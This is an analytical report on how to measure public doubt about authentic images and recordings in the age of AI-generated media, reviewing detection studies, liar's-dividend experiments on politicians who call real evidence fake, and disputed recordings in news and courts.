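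The top two groups were equally good at telling the images apart, but one leaned towards answering "AI" and the other towards "real". Political content may explain the difference, since people have reasons to distrust campaign images that don't apply to holiday photos. But the studies also differed in their participants, authentic photos and mix of items, so we can't tell what caused it. Two thirds of the images in Geissler and colleagues' study were synthetic, but untrained viewers called only 46% of the images fake, about what you would expect if they assumed an even split.

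By their rates, the viewers who leaned towards "real" would still be wrong about 83% of the images they called AI in a feed where 5% of images are fake. But they would call only 18% of the feed AI, instead of 38%. The false-alarm rate is therefore a more informative indicator of belief in authentic evidence than the share of accusations that are wrong, which is high for almost anyone when fakes are rare.

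Adena and colleagues had 2,870 British adults read a real article about protests in California, illustrated with either the original wire-service photo or an AI version of it. They asked whether the image was AI-generated only after people had read the article, so nobody studied the image with that question in mind. Of those shown the authentic photo, 47.2% said it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% of those shown the AI version. Printing the agency's credit under the authentic photo lowered the first figure only to 42.9%.

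Nearly half of respondents called a genuine news photo synthetic, but many may have been guessing because they had to answer yes or no. If 80% had no idea and guessed evenly, guessing would account for 40 points, and only about 7% would have actually thought the photo was synthetic. The d' of roughly zero fits this explanation. Still, respondents who thought the image was AI rated the outlet's quality lower, even when the photo was authentic. Some of that link may arise because people who distrust an outlet are more suspicious of its pictures.

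Tests for general suspicion have to measure doubt about authentic items. Casu, Guarnera and Zangara tested 746 people for "impostor bias", a pervasive scepticism about images, and report finding it because participants consistently expressed more doubt about AI-generated images. People who can tell real images from fake ones would show the same pattern, so a rise in impostor bias would have to show up as more doubt about genuine images.

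### Doubt that depends on party

Participants in *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* often misjudged authentic images that conflicted with their party's views. An average acceptance rate can hide this pattern. If viewers accept 75% of the genuine photos that suit their side and 53% of those that don't, the average is 64%, the same as in a population that accepts 64% of both kinds. The two populations would respond very differently to a genuine photo of a politician taking a bribe.

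Measuring the difference requires calculating F separately for images that favour each respondent's party and images that oppose it, and reporting the gap. A test with only neutral pictures, such as landscapes or strangers' faces, would not find this gap.

A gap can appear even when people reason well. Someone who thinks a candidate is honest will start out more doubtful that a compromising photo of that candidate is genuine, so two careful viewers can judge the same image differently. Some respondents may also just be supporting their side. Whatever the reason, a widening gap would mean that authentic evidence is becoming less able to change the minds of the people it ought to surprise. In the same experiment, people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking were better at recognising both synthetic and authentic images, while knowledge of generative AI mainly helped with the synthetic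 ones.

### Whether lessons help

Studies of media literacy lessons can directly test whether people can learn to catch fakes without losing faith in real evidence. In November 2023, *Echoes of Doubt* randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to three groups. One group watched a two-minute video about making political disinformation with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, which used a fabricated conviction of Vladimir Putin as its example. Another watched a video about making art with the same tools, and the third watched no video. Everyone then saw four genuine news items and four false ones made with AI, and answered whether each event had occurred.

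The disinformation video did not improve discernment. The average d' was 0.14 in that group and 0.12 in the group without a video. But the video made people more likely to call an item fake. The odds ratio was 1.16, which would raise a 50% share of "fake" answers to about 54%. The researchers found no sign that this effect was limited to false news. Many viewers wrote that they felt scared and did not know "what to believe anymore".

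The rise in suspicion is statistically significant in the analysis of individual answers but not in the comparison of average c between groups (−0.07 without a video and −0.22 after the disinformation video). The analysis of individual answers is probably the better guide, because each person's c is a crude estimate based on only eight items. The very low d' is also weak evidence about Canadians in general, because the researchers pretested the items and avoided ones that were too easy or too hard.

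Geissler and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion from a study of 1,200 Americans, 1,112 of whom remained after quality checks. They compared five types of training with no training. The most successful type gave people written hints about common errors, such as merged hands or a saucer floating under a cup, each with an example. It raised accuracy on deepfake images from 61.3% to 74.3%, while written hints alone raised it to 68.8%. A game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how image generators work made no significant difference.

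The data did not establish the researchers' conclusion that training had maintained trust in real images. Accuracy on real images was 84.0% without training and 80.0% after the illustrated hints. The researchers had decided in advance to count a difference within five points either way as no change, but the range of plausible effects ran from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 9.2, so they could not rule out a loss of more than five points.

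Signal detection also shows that much of the gain came from extra suspicion. Using the average rates, d' rose from 1.28 to 1.49, so people did get better at telling images apart, but the threshold c fell from 0.35 to 0.09. Even if d' had not changed, that shift in threshold would have raised accuracy on deepfakes from 61% to about 71%, which is ten of the 13 points gained. The written hints alone brought d' to 1.44 and c to 0.23, which is three quarters of the improvement in discernment with about half the added suspicion. Differences this small could be sampling error, but they are a reason to compare trainings by d' and c instead of by how many fakes people catch.

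People became readier to say "fake" in both the Canadian and American experiments, but discernment improved only in the American one, which taught people what to look for. That gain was no longer statistically significant two weeks later. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* had found the same side effect earlier, when people who received advice seemed simply to label more images as deepfakes. Learning to spot visible errors should help less as image generators stop making them, but the added suspicion may not shrink with the benefit.

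People can be led to doubt false material without also doubting true material, at least on a small scale. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, asked people to rate how realistic and surprising each picture was, and how much evidence it gave for its headline, before asking whether they believed the headline. On a scale from 0 to 10, their belief in false headlines averaged 4.14, compared with 4.41 in a group that skipped the ratings. Belief in true headlines was about 4.8 in both groups. The effect is small and comes from comparing two experiments with different participants, but asking people to examine a picture seems less likely to make them doubt true material than showing them a frightening video.

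### Whether belief has changed over time

Studies from different years are a poor substitute for a time series, because the choice of images strongly affects the result. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people between August 2025 and January 2026 on portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 had produced in July 2025, and found an average accuracy of 85.2%. At about the same time, Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, reported 54% for 165 people judging images chosen for their difficulty. Depending on which result came first, the difference could be mistaken for a large decline or a large improvement in people's accuracy over time.

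Image generators also keep changing. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, cites work in which people were substantially worse at detecting images from more advanced models. Kim and Kim say that detection changes over time and present their figures as results from a single point in time. A decline in d' could therefore mean that people have become worse at detection or that fakes have improved.

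None of these studies showed the same items to comparable samples in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so they can't show whether belief in authentic evidence fell as synthetic content spread. *Echoes of Doubt* ends by calling for longitudinal research of this kind. The closest to a repeated measurement is the two-week follow-up by Geissler and colleagues, which used different pictures and had fewer participants. The untrained group's accuracy on real images went from 84.0% to 81.7%, and the researchers found no significant change. A two-point fall in belief in a yearly survey would be about the same size.

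### A survey design for repeated use

A survey that tracks belief in authentic evidence should show real and synthetic items in realistic proportions. If 2,000 people each judge 20 items and 5% are synthetic, the survey collects 38,000 judgements of authentic items and 2,000 of synthetic ones. That is enough to estimate how often the sample as a whole believes each kind of item, but not to calculate d' for each person. The synthetic judgements should cover at least a hundred different images so that a few unusually good fakes don't determine the result.

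The realistic proportion of synthetic to authentic items will change as exposure changes, and people's thresholds may change with it. It therefore makes sense to give a random fifth of the sample a half-and-half mix in every wave. Comparing that group across years holds the mix constant, and comparing it with the main group in the same year shows how much the mix affects people's answers.

The questions need a "not sure" option. Geissler and colleagues left out a neutral answer because it lets people avoid committing. A survey can avoid this problem by first offering "real", "AI-generated" and "not sure", then asking those who are unsure to choose between the first two. The first answer separates people who reject an authentic photo from people who cannot tell, and the second allows comparison with older studies. It also helps to ask separately whether the event happened, as the Canadian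 researchers did, because people can use an AI-generated picture to illustrate something true.

Authentic items should come from the same places as the synthetic ones and look the way they do when people encounter them. Poor quality alone can cause doubt. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) laid a faint moving double over a genuine educational video, and viewers found its message less credible. Genuine footage of a riot or an air strike is often shaky and compressed, so a survey that used only crisp professional photos would overestimate how readily people believe such footage.

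Each wave needs new items, because old fakes soon stop resembling current ones, and a fixed set of anchor items to show whether people have changed. Suppose viewers accept 80% of both the anchor photos and the new photos as real in the first year, then 74% of the anchors and 70% of that year's new photos in the second. The six-point fall on the anchors is a change in the viewers, and the other four points come from the new photos being harder to believe. The cause of that change would still be unknown, since politicians who call real recordings fake could have the same effect as synthetic content.

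Anchors become less reliable over time because some will become famous, and seeing a picture before can change how believable it seems. Researchers have measured this effect directly in experiments on repeated viewing. The survey team should keep the anchors unpublished, ask respondents whether they recognise each one, and exclude their answers about any they do. Replacing a quarter of the anchors at a time, after using the old and new ones together for one wave, keeps results comparable across waves.

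Data cleaning can also remove the people a survey is meant to count. Geissler and colleagues excluded participants who gave the same answer for every image, a normal precaution against careless respondents. But someone who has stopped believing any picture would also answer "fake" every time. Surveys should identify careless respondents in other ways, such as attention checks and completion times, and keep everyone else who answers "fake" throughout.

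## Testing how much liars gain by calling real evidence fake

The surveys in the previous section measure the doubt that people reach on their own. Someone embarrassed by a genuine recording can add to that doubt by calling it fake, and researchers can test how much this liar's dividend is worth. They show people a true and damaging story about a politician, randomly vary the politician's reply, and compare the support that remains:

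- Dividend = average support after a false claim of fakery − average support after silence

Researchers usually express the result in standard deviations. A dividend of 0.2 means the average person who heard the false claim is more supportive than about 58% of people who heard no reply.

Studies need to measure belief in the scandal, trust in the media and support for the politician separately. A politician who calls real evidence fake may gain support by looking combative, without convincing anyone that the story is false.

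### Five experiments in the United States

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran their main tests on 15,287 American adults. Each respondent learned of a real offensive remark by a former politician, either a Democrat (Jesse Jackson or John Murtha) or a Republican (Tim James or Todd Akin). Some watched a clip of about ten seconds, and others read a transcript. The researchers wrote the replies attributed to the politicians, and told respondents so at the end.

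*The Liar's Dividend* tested two kinds of false claim by politicians. The "informational uncertainty" claim appeals to general confusion. Its central line, according to the researchers' summary for Brookings, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes this election*, is "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The "oppositional rallying" claim blames the politician's opponents for the story and appeals to supporters. The table lists the paper's five experiments.

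| Study | Fieldwork | Respondents | Scandal shown as | Replies compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty claim, rallying claim |
| 2 | Spring 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Silence, uncertainty claim with or without a fact-check; then silence or rallying claim for a second scandal |
| 3 | October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Uncertainty claim, plain denial, apology |
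| 4 | November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty claim, rallying claim |
| 5 | November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | Silence, uncertainty claim, rallying claim |

Respondents then rated, on a five-point scale, whether they would support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them and donate to them. The researchers combined the four answers into one index. Studies 1 and 4 used the same design 21 months apart and produced these dividends, in standard deviations:

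| Claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Oppositional rallying | 0.15 | 0.21 | Not significant | 0.14 |

For text, seven of the eight tests in Studies 1, 2, 4 and 5 found a significant gain, with pooled estimates of 0.17 for the uncertainty claim and 0.21 for the rallying claim. In Study 1, about 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim. In Study 4, the share fell from 58% to about 49%.

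*Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* shows that most of the independents in Study 5 who stopped opposing the politician became neutral, not supportive. The uncertainty claim cut the share of independents who opposed the politician from 53% to 35%, while the neutral share rose from 31% to 44% and the share of supporters from 16% to 21%. Among people from the opposing party, the claim reduced strong opposition from 42% to 31% but did not increase support. In the politician's own party, support rose from 31% to 40%. A false claim therefore seems to work partly by leaving people undecided, which may be enough for a politician who mainly worries that voters will turn out against them.

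### How much of the gain depends on the claim of fakery

Politicians denied scandals long before anyone could blame AI. The dividend therefore has two parts, the benefit of denying anything at all and the extra benefit of saying that someone faked the evidence:

- (False claim − silence) = (plain denial − silence) + (false claim − plain denial)

Study 3 measured the second part. Support was 0.06 standard deviations higher after the uncertainty claim than after a plain denial, but the difference was not statistically significant. If Study 3 is comparable with the others, a plain denial would account for about 0.11 of the pooled dividend of 0.17, or roughly two thirds. This fits Simon and Altay's argument that the technology adds at most a marginal advantage to an old excuse.

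Their argument does not quite follow from the result, though. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may work better now that people expect fakes. The experiments could not test this because they had no comparable measurement from before deepfakes. If synthetic content makes both kinds of denial more effective, the gap between them can stay at 0.06 while the total dividend grows.

Claiming uncertainty also worked better than apologizing, by 0.10 standard deviations, which gives politicians a practical incentive to lie after a scandal.

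### Video evidence

The researchers expected false claims to work less well against video than against text, because people find it harder to believe that a video is fake. In 2021 neither claim produced a significant gain against video, and both did significantly worse than against text. In 2022 the rallying claim produced a gain of 0.14 against video, while the uncertainty claim again had no significant effect.

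The 2022 data suggest that politicians may have gained from disputing real video. The supporting material reports an analysis that drops the donation question, to which few people agree whatever the politician says. The uncertainty claim's gain against video was 0.063, with a standard error of 0.053. The 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with a gain as large as the pooled gain for text. When the researchers combined the two claims, as originally planned, the gain was 0.106 for video, which was significant, and 0.233 for text. The best reading of the 2022 experiment is that the dividend for video was about half the dividend for text.

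The difference between 2021 and 2022 is not good evidence of a trend. With groups this small, sampling error alone could produce a change of about 0.17, so even a rise in the rallying claim's gain from zero in 2021 to 0.14 in 2022 would be within that margin. The samples also differed. Participants in Study 1 came from the survey company Lucid, where 44% of respondents passed both attention checks and 28% were Republicans. Participants in Study 4 came from Prolific, where 96% passed the checks and 12% were Republicans. Study 4 also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger.

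The share of respondents who had not heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in Study 1 to 8% in Study 4. This is consistent with Chesney and Citron's prediction that the liar's dividend grows as people learn about fakes, but so much else changed between the samples that awareness may have had nothing to do with it.

The politician called the video a deepfake but called the text story false and misleading, which complicates the comparison between the two formats. Accusing someone of manufacturing a video is a more specific claim, and perhaps less plausible, so the wording may explain part of the difference between the formats.

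### Belief, media trust and fact-checks

Studies 1, 2 and 4 found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. Respondents in those studies said whether they believed "the story about the politician", which could mean the original report or the politician's account of it. The question in Study 5 quoted the remark, and respondents said whether the politician "really said" it. With that question, 44% of the silence group believed the scandal, compared with 36% after the uncertainty claim and 35% after the rallying claim.

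The clearer question deserves more weight, but it appears in only one experiment. Belief may also not be the main reason these claims win support. In Study 2, respondents who believed the politician's claim were no less likely than others to believe the scandal (correlation −0.003). Some of them may have answered out of loyalty, or may not have noticed that the two beliefs conflict.

None of the four experiments with a silence group found a significant fall in trust in the media. Only 23% to 33% of people in the silence groups trusted the media, so trust had limited room to fall, and one false claim about one old scandal is a weak treatment. Study 3 found that trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty claim than after an apology. The researchers suggest that an apology may raise trust because it confirms that the press reported accurately. If so, a society whose politicians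 stopped apologising could lose some trust in the media even though no single false claim lowered it.

Study 2 also tested a correction. Some respondents read the uncertainty claim and then a statement, attributed to a non-partisan fact-checking organisation, that the politician had made the remarks as reported. Compared with staying silent, the claim alone gained the politician 0.077, while the claim followed by the fact-check left the politician 0.012 worse off.

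This is weaker evidence for fact-checking than it looks. The gain of 0.077 was the smallest in the series and only borderline significant, so there was little for the fact-check to remove. Everyone in that group also read the fact-check immediately after the false claim. Outside an experiment, it may arrive days later and reach only some of the people who heard the politician. When the researchers offered Study 2's respondents links about spotting fake news, fewer than 2% clicked on them.

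### A much larger effect in Germany

Grohmann, Halle and Appel suspected that Schiff and colleagues had underestimated the liar's dividend for video, because respondents had rated half of the American clips as somewhat familiar and people tend to believe familiar material more readily. In early 2024, for *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, they showed 182 people in Germany, 63% of them students, clips that few would know.

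The clips showed two American state legislators, Dade Phelan of Texas and Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring their speech. Participants imagined seeing the clip on social media alongside an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake, worded to appeal to informational uncertainty.

Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.22 points higher on a seven-point scale. That is about one standard deviation, ten times the advantage the uncertainty claim had over an apology in the American text experiment. They were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated. On a scale where 4 means undecided, Phelan's clip averaged 5.21 after the deepfake claim and 4.09 after the apology, and Comey's averaged 4.12 and 3.32. Trust in the media did not differ significantly.

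Grohmann and colleagues call this a liar's dividend for video. By the definition at the start of this section it is not yet one, because nobody in the experiment saw a politician stay silent. The difference they measured also has two parts:

- (False claim − apology) = (false claim − silence) + (silence − apology)

Suppose participants would rate a politician who stayed silent at 4.2 points. If they rated one who called the evidence a deepfake at 4.2 and one who apologized at 3.0, the experiment would show a gap of 1.2 even though lying gained nothing over silence. If they would rate the silent politician at 3.0 instead, the whole gap would be a gain from lying.

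An apology would plausibly do a lot of damage in this kind of scandal, because a slurred speech could come from tiredness, medication or illness, and an apology rules those out. In the American clips, everyone could hear the offensive remark, so an apology revealed less.

The mediation analysis also suggests that the claim did not work mainly by discrediting the video. Only an estimated 0.20 of the 1.22-point effect came through people's doubts about the video. The remaining 1.01 points came from something else, which could be the damage done by admitting to being drunk. This split is rough because the researchers did not randomly assign doubt.

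Comparing the groups' doubt about the video raises the same difficulty, because an apology tells viewers that the clip is genuine. The higher suspicion in the other group may therefore partly reflect reassurance in the apology group. Grohmann and colleagues acknowledge that future experiments should consider a condition with no response. Their result establishes that some viewers will go along with a false claim about an authentic video, but not that the dividend for video rose between 2022 and 2024.

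### Evidence since realistic video became common

There seems to be no replication from 2025 or 2026 that compares falsely calling evidence fake with staying silent. The American results for video therefore date from before most people could make a convincing fake, and viewers now have better reasons to take such a claim seriously.

*Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (Utah Valley University, 2026) reports that 58.7% of participants were convinced that synthetic videos were real. People who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes were no better at recognising them than people who were not at all familiar. The study compared how deepfakes and authentic media affect opinion, but it didn't test the effects of a politician's replies, so it can't show how much a politician gains by calling real evidence fake.

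If the public doubts video in general, people might be easier to persuade that a particular genuine clip is fake. But the dividend might still be smaller, because a politician who stays silent would benefit from the doubt too. Suppose people rate a politician 3.0 on a five-point scale when they have heard of no scandal. At first, a genuine video lowers the rating to 2.4 if the politician stays silent and to 2.5 if the politician calls it fake. Five years later, the ratings are 2.90 and 2.95. The dividend has halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, but the damage to a silent politician has fallen further, from 0.60 to 0.10.

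None of the experiments above had a group that saw no scandal, so they can't separate these cases or show how much of a scandal's damage a false claim repairs. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations could repair nearly all of the damage or a tenth of it.

### A yearly experiment

To find out whether the dividend is growing, a research team would have to repeat one experiment every year with the same text and video stimuli and the same replies. One group would see no scandal. Each of the others would see the authentic scandal followed by no reply, a plain denial, an apology, the uncertainty claim or the rallying claim.

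The design also needs politicians who are telling the truth. Two groups should see a fabricated scandal, and the politician should say nothing to one group and truthfully call the scandal fake to the other. The truthful denial may gain the politician little. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested 2,085 people and found that fake scandal videos harmed an innocent politician, while text-only fakes did not. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) found that videos influenced even participants who believed a warning that they were fake. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment with American and Dutch participants in which fact-checks reduced belief in a deepfake without restoring the politician's reputation.

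The comparisons between groups would then answer separate questions:

| Comparison | Quantity it measures |
|---|---|
| False claim − silence | The liar's dividend |
| False claim − plain denial | The extra benefit of blaming fakery |
| False claim − apology | The incentive to lie instead of admitting the truth |
| No scandal − silence | The damage that authentic evidence does |
| True claim − silence, after a fabricated scandal | The protection available to an innocent politician |

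If falsely calling evidence fake helps a person as much as truthfully doing so, the public is giving liars and victims equal credit. A healthier result would be a large gain for true claims and a small one for false claims, and the difference between the two is worth tracking as a separate indicator.

The experiment has to be large because it measures how a difference between groups changes from year to year. With n people in each group, the standard error of one year's dividend is √(2/n) standard deviations, and the standard error of the change between two years is √(4/n). A study has an 80% chance of detecting a change about 2.8 times its standard error. With 800 people per group, that is a change of 0.2 standard deviations, enough to detect a rise in the video dividend from zero to the 2022 level for text. Seven groups for each of the two formats and one shared group without a scandal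 make 15 groups, or 12,000 people a year. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take four times as many people.

A yearly version of the American experiments would need several changes. The team should recruit through the same company each year, with quotas for party, and either avoid the weeks around an election or always run at the same point in the electoral cycle. The false claims should use the same words for text and video. The question about belief should quote the remark, as in Study 5. Trust in the media is too low to be a sensitive measure alone, so respondents should also judge an unrelated authentic clip, which would show whether a false claim makes them doubt other evidence.

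Repeating the same scandals makes results comparable across years, but new respondents know less about the politicians each year. The overlap method for anchor photos works here too. Researchers can replace one scandal in four each year, after a survey wave that includes both the old scandal and its replacement.

The fabricated scandals raise an ethical problem that Schiff and colleagues avoided by using only real remarks. Former politicians could consent to appear in them, though those who agree may not be typical. The team also has to decide when to tell respondents the truth. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested labels that falsely discredited an authentic political speech and surveyed participants in two waves, with 788 people in the second. A similar follow-up would show whether a dividend outlasts the survey, but it would leave some people misinformed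 about a real person until the second wave. A compromise is to follow up only a random subset after two weeks and debrief everyone else immediately.

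## Recording false claims of fakery, and the time it takes to settle them, in real events

Experiments can estimate how much a politician gains by calling a genuine recording fake. Only real events show how often politicians try it and how many people believe them, and most of the evidence about that is anecdotal. To turn anecdotes into an indicator, a researcher needs two numbers:

- Denial rate = authentic damaging recordings that their subject called AI-made ÷ all authenticated damaging recordings
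- Acceptance = share of the people who heard a denial who believed it

Suppose 200 damaging recordings of politicians prove genuine in one year, and the politicians call 30 of them AI-made, a denial rate of 15%. If that rate rises to 30% the next year while acceptance of the denials falls from 10% to 5%, politicians are using the excuse more often but with less success, and anecdotes alone would show only the increase in use.

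### Why anecdotes give the wrong rate

Failed denials tend to go unrecorded. Suppose six of the 30 denials convince many people and the other 24 fail. If journalists write about all six successes and a quarter of the failures, an archive of press reports contains 12 denials. The denial rate calculated from that archive would be 6% instead of 15%, and half of all denials would appear to work when only a fifth do.

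The most successful denials are missing too. If everyone accepts that a genuine recording is fake, nobody authenticates it, so it appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

The denominator can be too small, because fact-checkers have little reason to authenticate a recording that nobody disputes. If they formally check the 30 disputed recordings and only ten others, the measured denial rate is 75%.

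The remedy is to start with the recordings and then look for denials. A research team could list every damaging recording that a fixed set of news outlets published in a month and judge whether each is authentic by the same standard of evidence, such as the original file, a second recording of the same event or the subject's own confirmation. It would then record each subject's response over the following weeks as silence, confirmation, a complaint about context, a plain denial or a claim of AI.

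Some recordings will stay unresolved. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* summarises an event where Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, described three contested audio recordings. Two were real, including one that a politician had dismissed as AI. In the third, a military leader appeared to call over a walkie-talkie for civilians to be bombed, and Gregory's experts could not establish whether it was genuine.

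Unresolved cases can greatly widen the range of possible denial rates. Suppose 60 of 100 damaging recordings prove authentic, ten prove fake and 30 stay unresolved, and the subjects blame AI for 12 of the authentic ones and 20 of the unresolved ones. The true share of authentic recordings blamed on AI could be as low as 17%, if only the ten unresolved recordings that nobody denied are authentic, or as high as 40%, if only the 20 that were denied are authentic.

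The closest thing to a published rate comes from WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which analyses suspicious media for journalists and human rights defenders. WITNESS (2026) told Meta's Oversight Board that about a third of submitted cases involve authentic media falsely labelled as AI. This is not a denial rate, because people submit files they already doubt, and the third includes mistakes by confused viewers as well as denials by politicians. WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026) describes what seems to be the same third more narrowly, as people "flat out denying that an event occurred".

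WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* adds that 36% of the force's cases gave no reliable result. If both figures applied to the same cases, just over half of those the experts could settle would be genuine material that someone had called fake.

### A denial that failed in Sudan

In mid-2023, soon after civil war broke out in Sudan, someone leaked an authentic recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol and two associates talking about the 2018 revolution and prominent political leaders. Ardol posted a statement on X calling the recording AI-generated and arguing that anyone's voice was now easy to imitate. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, coded the most-liked comments under Ardol's post and compared them with the comments under an audio deepfake that the Israeli presenter Jonny Gould posted in March 2024, in which the head of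 Sudan's army seemed to order an attack on civilians.

| | Ardol's false denial | Gould's deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Comments analysed | 105 | 106 |
| Distrusted the post | 91.4% | 82.1% |
| Trusted the post | 1.9% | 9.4% |
| Reasons for distrust that concerned AI | 35.2% | 10.3% |
| Reasons for distrust that concerned the person posting | 16.4% | 37% |

"Distrust" had opposite implications for the two recordings. People who distrusted Ardol's post believed the recording, and only two of the 105 comments accepted the denial. Under Gould's post, about 24 comments, by the published percentages, distrusted the caption without disputing the audio, for instance by defending the supposed orders as militarily sensible. These and the ten comments that trusted the post suggest that up to a third of the commenters may have taken the fake recording as real.

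Many commenters rejected Ardol's denial because the recording had overlapping voices, inside jokes and local jargon, which they thought AI could not yet produce. African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan* likewise describes voice-cloning models as unable to produce convincing Sudanese dialects. This evidence against a denial gets weaker as models improve, so a similar denial might be more widely believed today. Other commenters thought badly of Ardol, and people might have been more willing to believe a popular politician.

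The 1.9% is also a poor estimate of how many Sudanese believed Ardol. Mohamed compared only one denial with one deepfake, after dropping other posts that were hard to interpret, and the comment labels still depended on subjective judgement after three passes. The study covers only X and leaves out comments with profanity. Ranking by likes is probably the biggest distortion, because comments that match the majority view tend to get the most likes. If 70% of readers disbelieved a denial and 30% believed it, almost all of the top hundred comments could still express disbelief.

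Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army spread the claim that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that every later video of him was made with AI. Mohamed cites a survey by the Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports, in which 52.6% of the 378 respondents who had seen a video of Hemedti after his supposed death believed it was real. The rest distrusted it or were unsure.

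Hemedti's opponents spread the doubt about the videos, and many people may have wanted them to be fake. Hemedti had good reason to want people to believe the videos, so this was not a case of the liar's dividend. A record of disputed recordings should therefore note who first called each one fake, and the denial rate should include only claims made by the person in the recording.

### Disputed recordings in 2025 and 2026

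The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, faced similar claims during the 2026 war with Iran. *«Είναι AI»* (Βλαχάκης, 2026), an article on a Greek technology site, reports that a trick of the light at a press conference made him seem to have a sixth finger, once a common flaw in AI images. Netanyahu then posted a video from a café to disprove rumours of his death, holding up both hands to show his fingers. Many users called that video AI too. Detection tools contradicted one another, and one gave doubters a precise-looking number by scoring the genuine video as 96.9% AI.

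A case from Bolivia shows how much work it can take to prove that a damaging recording is real. In a recording leaked in 2025, the former president Evo Morales seemed to be planning to disrupt the elections. Wojciak and anlen (2025) report in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that WITNESS's experts had only a recording of the leaked file playing on another device. A linguist and native Spanish speaker helped to confirm that it was authentic by studying the rhythm and grammar of the speech. The case counts in the denominator of the denial rate whatever Morales said about the recording, but in the numerator only if he called it AI-made.

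Coders also have to separate claims of fakery from other excuses. In February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump initially suggested that another country might have fired it, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American. Trump's remark disputed who was responsible without blaming AI, so it should count as an ordinary denial. Without that distinction, a rise in ordinary wartime denials could look like a rise in the liar's dividend.

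Doubts about whether a recording is real can also surface long after it is published. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) rebutted a community note that had called a genuine video of the actor fake. The video had been online since the summer of 2025, so a study that followed videos for only a month would have counted it as undisputed.

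### Challenges in court

Courts look like a good place to count false claims of fakery, because lawyers have to object formally and judges have to rule on the objections. A claim can also help the side making it even if the judges reject it. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, makes this argument about the International Criminal Court, whose judges have not yet had to decide a deepfake objection. A commander on trial might say that AI cloned the voice giving an unlawful order. That claim can delay the trial, force both sides to pay for experts and reduce the weight the judges give to the recording.

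Claiming that evidence is fake takes almost no effort, whereas refuting the claim may require the original file, platform records and laboratory analysis. Dashti proposes that the objector give a specific reason for doubting the item before the court examines it more closely. Dashti does not conclude that courts should dismiss such objections, since a defendant without money for experts may have real grounds for suspicion.

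In 2023 Tesla's lawyers, defending a US lawsuit over a fatal crash, argued that videos of Elon Musk speaking at a 2016 conference might be deepfakes, although they had been on YouTube for years. The argument deeply troubled the judge, who ordered Musk to testify under oath. In the trial of Guy Reffitt over the January 6th riot, the defence asked an FBI agent whether AI had altered a video of the defendant. The court allowed the questions even though the defence could offer nothing to support the theory, according to Mitchell, a law student who reviewed such cases.

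The best count comes from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. In January 2026 it asked federal trial and bankruptcy judges whether anyone had challenged a video, photograph or audio item in their courts as a deepfake. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports that 15 of the 929 judges who answered, or 1.6%, said yes. Ten of them had seen one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four each, for a total of 24 to 28.

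These are challenges of any kind, including justified ones. The researchers could trace only four cases, and none clearly involved authentic evidence falsely called AI-made. In one, the expert report arrived too late for the court to consider. Another concerned a zoomed-in clip. In the third, an informant had given the government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. In the fourth, the court's records show no sign of a dispute.

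That last case suggests that records alone would miss some challenges, because lawyers may raise them orally or settle them before a ruling. The survey avoids this problem by asking judges, but only 45% responded, and those who had met a challenge may have been more willing to answer. It also has no count of the recordings that parties introduced, so 1.6% is a share of judges and cannot be used to estimate the share of evidence that lawyers dispute.

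Legal rules can also change the count. The committee has drafted a rule, 901(c), under which a party alleging AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is fake. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee declined in 2026 to publish the draft for public comment, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The rule would probably reduce the number of baseless challenges even if lawyers and jurors remained just as suspicious.

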